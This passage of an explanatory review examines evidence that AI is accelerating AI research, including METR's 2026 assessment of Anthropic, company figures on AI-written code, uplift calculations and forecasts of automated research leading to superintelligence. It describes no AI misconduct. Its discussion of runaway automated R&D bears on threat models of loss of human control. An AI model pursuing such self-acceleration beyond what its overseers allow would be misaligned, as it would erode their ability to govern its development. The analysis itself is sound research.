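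The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, and the study leaves out reasoning models and other advances since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did vary the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

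Other estimates are higher, partly because they cover more. Cunningham and colleagues cite two that cover the whole process of building a model, not just its initial training. The next table converts each rate into r, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.3 times | 0.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, budgets of leading models | 2.1 times | 0.7 |
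| Ho and colleagues, initial training | about 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The most relevant rate for a software intelligence explosion is how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. None of these studies has data on that situation.

### From human researchers to automated ones

Past returns could overstate what automated researchers would achieve. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase in computing power let researchers try previously impractical ideas, and they found the easiest of those first. With fixed hardware, that supply of easy ideas would run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, capability eventually stops improving, however many researchers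 there are.

Data could be another limit. If most software progress comes from better training data, faster algorithm research might achieve less than expected from past returns, although AI can also filter data and design new practice problems. Ho and Whitfill add that Jones's model was built for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Automation might multiply that number by thousands within a few years, far outside anything economists have tested. A workforce that large could also run into the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes.

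But past returns could also understate future ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation of Gundlach's results, which is that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with the compute they had. Automated researchers could also check every experiment for mistakes before it starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare it with everything already known. Eth and Davidson think automated researchers might even replace machine learning with an approach that needs less experimentation.

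The largest unknown may be the value of better researchers, rather than more of them. Ho and Whitfill think the returns to greater intelligence might be extremely high, which would raise the effective r. But they note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if the aim is to increase intelligence itself.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because more analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle these questions. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, with AI agents replacing some researchers to reduce costs. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

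## Measurements of AI-driven speed-up inside the laboratories

By the second half of 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at the leading companies that outsiders could look for acceleration directly instead of inferring it from estimates of r.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data covered unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models itself (Brinsa,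 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. Anthropic's models now gain in about six months what used to take them a year.

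The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation is a reason to doubt the higher figure.

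Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it saw, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not disclose their contents. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

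The visit also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, whose differences Brinsa describes. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

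The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

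### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors, such as hiring, probably contributed a lot in late 2025 and less by October 2026.

The interviews support this only in part. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, and a third prefers a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. The staff had no consensus. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw much more than they could publish, including some of the evidence that METR used to choose between the explanations.

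METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured people working faster with AI. This supports the claim that progress is speeding up, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it will continue without people.

### The companies' own figures

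Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their work AI does. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports figures on code from Anthropic's securities filing. A September post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development estimates how much of the research Claude leads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for the company's agents.

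| Figure | Earlier | Later | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | not given | over 90% (September 2026) | Who writes the code, not who decides what to write |
| Anthropic's daily code per engineer | 1 (2024) | over 45 (third quarter of 2026) | Volume, not usefulness |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Who leads the work under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
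| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Success on the tasks that staff choose to hand over |

The share of research led by Claude has risen fastest, but it can't account for a doubled pace by itself. If the share measures working time and Claude's 26% took no time at all, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and research overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from work that people lead with AI's help, which is consistent with METR's interviews.

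OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These rates are valuable evidence because they come from real tasks rather than benchmark questions. However, researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October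 than the extrapolated horizon. Critics have replied that the ECI may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. These objections could shrink the gap considerably, but they would have to be very strong to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

### Why eight times more code is not eight times more research

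Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done. His simplest formula is:

U = M^β

U is the uplift, M is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is a half, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83, because the thinking, writing and discussion that take up the other half of their time do not speed up.

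The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values and found that they hardly changed the result. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers spend less time on coding, and AI must have made coding much faster for output to rise eightfold. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend most of their time on coding, and a smaller coding speed-up is enough to produce the same output. The last column of the table shows the results of his equations for the later figure of 45.

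| Elasticity | Coding speed-up implied by 8 times the code | Uplift at 8 times the code | Uplift at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 | 12.2 |

Kwa points out that the estimates agree at eight by mathematical coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect when M is close to e², or 7.4. At 45 the estimates differ more than threefold, so the newer, larger figure is less informative about uplift than the older one.

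Kwa also doubts that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, an eightfold increase in lines amounts to about a 4.4-fold increase in output. Researchers also use AI to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI also probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly, and this adjustment alone lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

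Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, but warns that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true uplift could be higher. But the volume of code is becoming a poor guide to the pace of research. The two reported figures, which have slightly different baselines, suggest that code per person grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, and nobody claims that research sped up by that much.

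Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so even an accurate figure for uplift doesn't measure how much faster research becomes. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, with compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

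### What researchers say about their own speed

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, because people are bad at judging this. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer with AI, according to the result Willison quotes, but Kwa reports that they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

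The trial tested tools that are now far out of date, so it is no evidence that AI slows down researchers today. It is still useful for showing how far developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, which was by about 40 percentage points. When METR repeated the trial later in 2025, some developers avoided taking part or held back certain tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because they need people who are willing to work without them.

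METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also favour enthusiasts.

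Surveys inside Anthropic have produced higher numbers. The median employee reported a fourfold gain in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned that figure and suggested that a third party run the surveys. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

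By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put their average speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The rise from four to 12 would still be informative if people exaggerated by the same factor each time, but there is no good reason to assume this, because the questions and the voters differed.

### From doubled progress to superintelligence

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a post published the day after it, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger uplift than it seems to. Her argument has five steps:

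1. Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, and AI is the main reason it remains this fast.
2. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. Since compute has not sped up, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, it rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
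4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce still grows at its old rate. After several months of this, the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold.
5. Better models will speed up researchers further, which will produce better models sooner. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year.

Step 2 depends on how much of past progress came from compute. If software contributed s to the past growth rate and compute contributed c, doubling the total rate while c stays the same requires software to contribute 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old contribution. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to compute having contributed between half as much as software and the same amount.

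The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure, because steps 2 and 3 both magnify it. The next table repeats the calculation for several estimates in METR's range, before the adjustment in step 4.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software progress compared with before | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
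| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Using 1.4, the figure that includes all developers, gives a result close to Kwa's estimate for coding agents. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure closely matches the Slack polls, but the polls are too unreliable to add much support. The uplift could be tenfold, but it could also be about threefold.

The assumption in step 3 also makes step 5 harder. When labour and experiments have equal weight and the supply of computing power is fixed, r has to be above 2 for automated research to keep accelerating, and most estimates of r are lower. The loop could still speed up if each improvement in AI adds more than a proportionate amount of labour, or if the supply of computing power keeps growing quickly.

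In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A modest rise in ECI has recently added a lot of research labour, which strengthens the first link in the loop. He thinks the next link, from more labour to more total research effort, looks only a little stronger than before.

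### Other explanations for the steeper line

A one-time jump could account for part of the change. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and METR also found that these scores made a lasting change more plausible.

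But a mixture of the two is still possible. In dprkay's version, scores jump at Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure is 1.69 if the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay believes they are versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

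Larger training runs are a less likely explanation for the acceleration, because METR saw Anthropic's compute data and was confident on this point. A shift of compute towards reinforcement learning is harder to rule out from outside. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. dprkay thinks that share may now be too high to double again. If the shift caused much of the acceleration, AECI scores should soon rise more slowly, whereas an AI-driven speed-up should continue.

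Developers train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks measure, which could also make scores rise faster without improving research ability as much. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. It considers the link to wider abilities uncertain and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Epoch AI had found no acceleration on its one test of unusual machine-learning problems, and its research-agent experiment showed that models can do poorly when they have to invent a method. Both results are compatible with a large gain in coding and other checkable tasks, which make up much of a laboratory's work.

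The remaining possibility is that the speed-up is real and caused by AI, but will soon meet a bottleneck. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson thinks a doubled pace refutes the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since more labour has already helped a great deal, but he considers claims of a later bottleneck more plausible.

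The cost of running the AI may be one limit on growth in its use. Based on OpenAI's figures, dprkay estimates that use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day at list prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it is about $190,000 over a year of 250 working days. Three more doublings would raise it to $1.5 million per researcher. Falling prices and less wasteful use could delay the problem, but use can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

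### Forecasters who had expected less

METR's figures surprised many people who already took rapid progress seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include several of the people behind *AI 2027*, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised and thought others should have taken the companies' own warnings more seriously. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he had thought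 it was at least most of a decade away.

Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although benchmark results had earlier fallen behind the scenario. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

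That forecast doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth, because one of their methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and still reaches the superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. If METR is right, their surprise is good evidence that the earlier model was too conservative. But it doesn't independently confirm the speed-up, because they name METR's assessment as their biggest reason for changing their minds.

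### What one change of slope can show

A doubled pace in October 2026 is consistent with at least three paths. The pace may have doubled abruptly in October 2025 and stayed there. It may have doubled gradually over the year and continue to grow exponentially, doubling every year. Or it may be growing hyperbolically, in which case the last doubling took a year, the next will take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, with the pace reaching infinity in October 2027. The table gives the average pace over different periods in each case, as a multiple of the old pace.

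| Period | Steady at 2 | Doubling every year | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Next 6 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Next 9 months | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Next 12 months | 2.0 | 2.9 | infinite |

The AECI slope of 1.9 over the past year fits a steady rate best. Smooth acceleration up to a pace of two would have produced an average of about 1.4, just below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But 1.4 is within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got from other reasonable analyses, and dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. This single change of slope therefore slightly favours a new steady rate, but it can't rule out the start of a hyperbola.

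Six more months of scores might not show which curve is right either. The three curves average 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 over that period, and an interval as wide as METR's would contain all three. After nine months the hyperbola would be clearly distinguishable from the other two, three months before its singularity. People who can see only released models would notice the difference even later, because Anthropic's staff start using new models before the public does.
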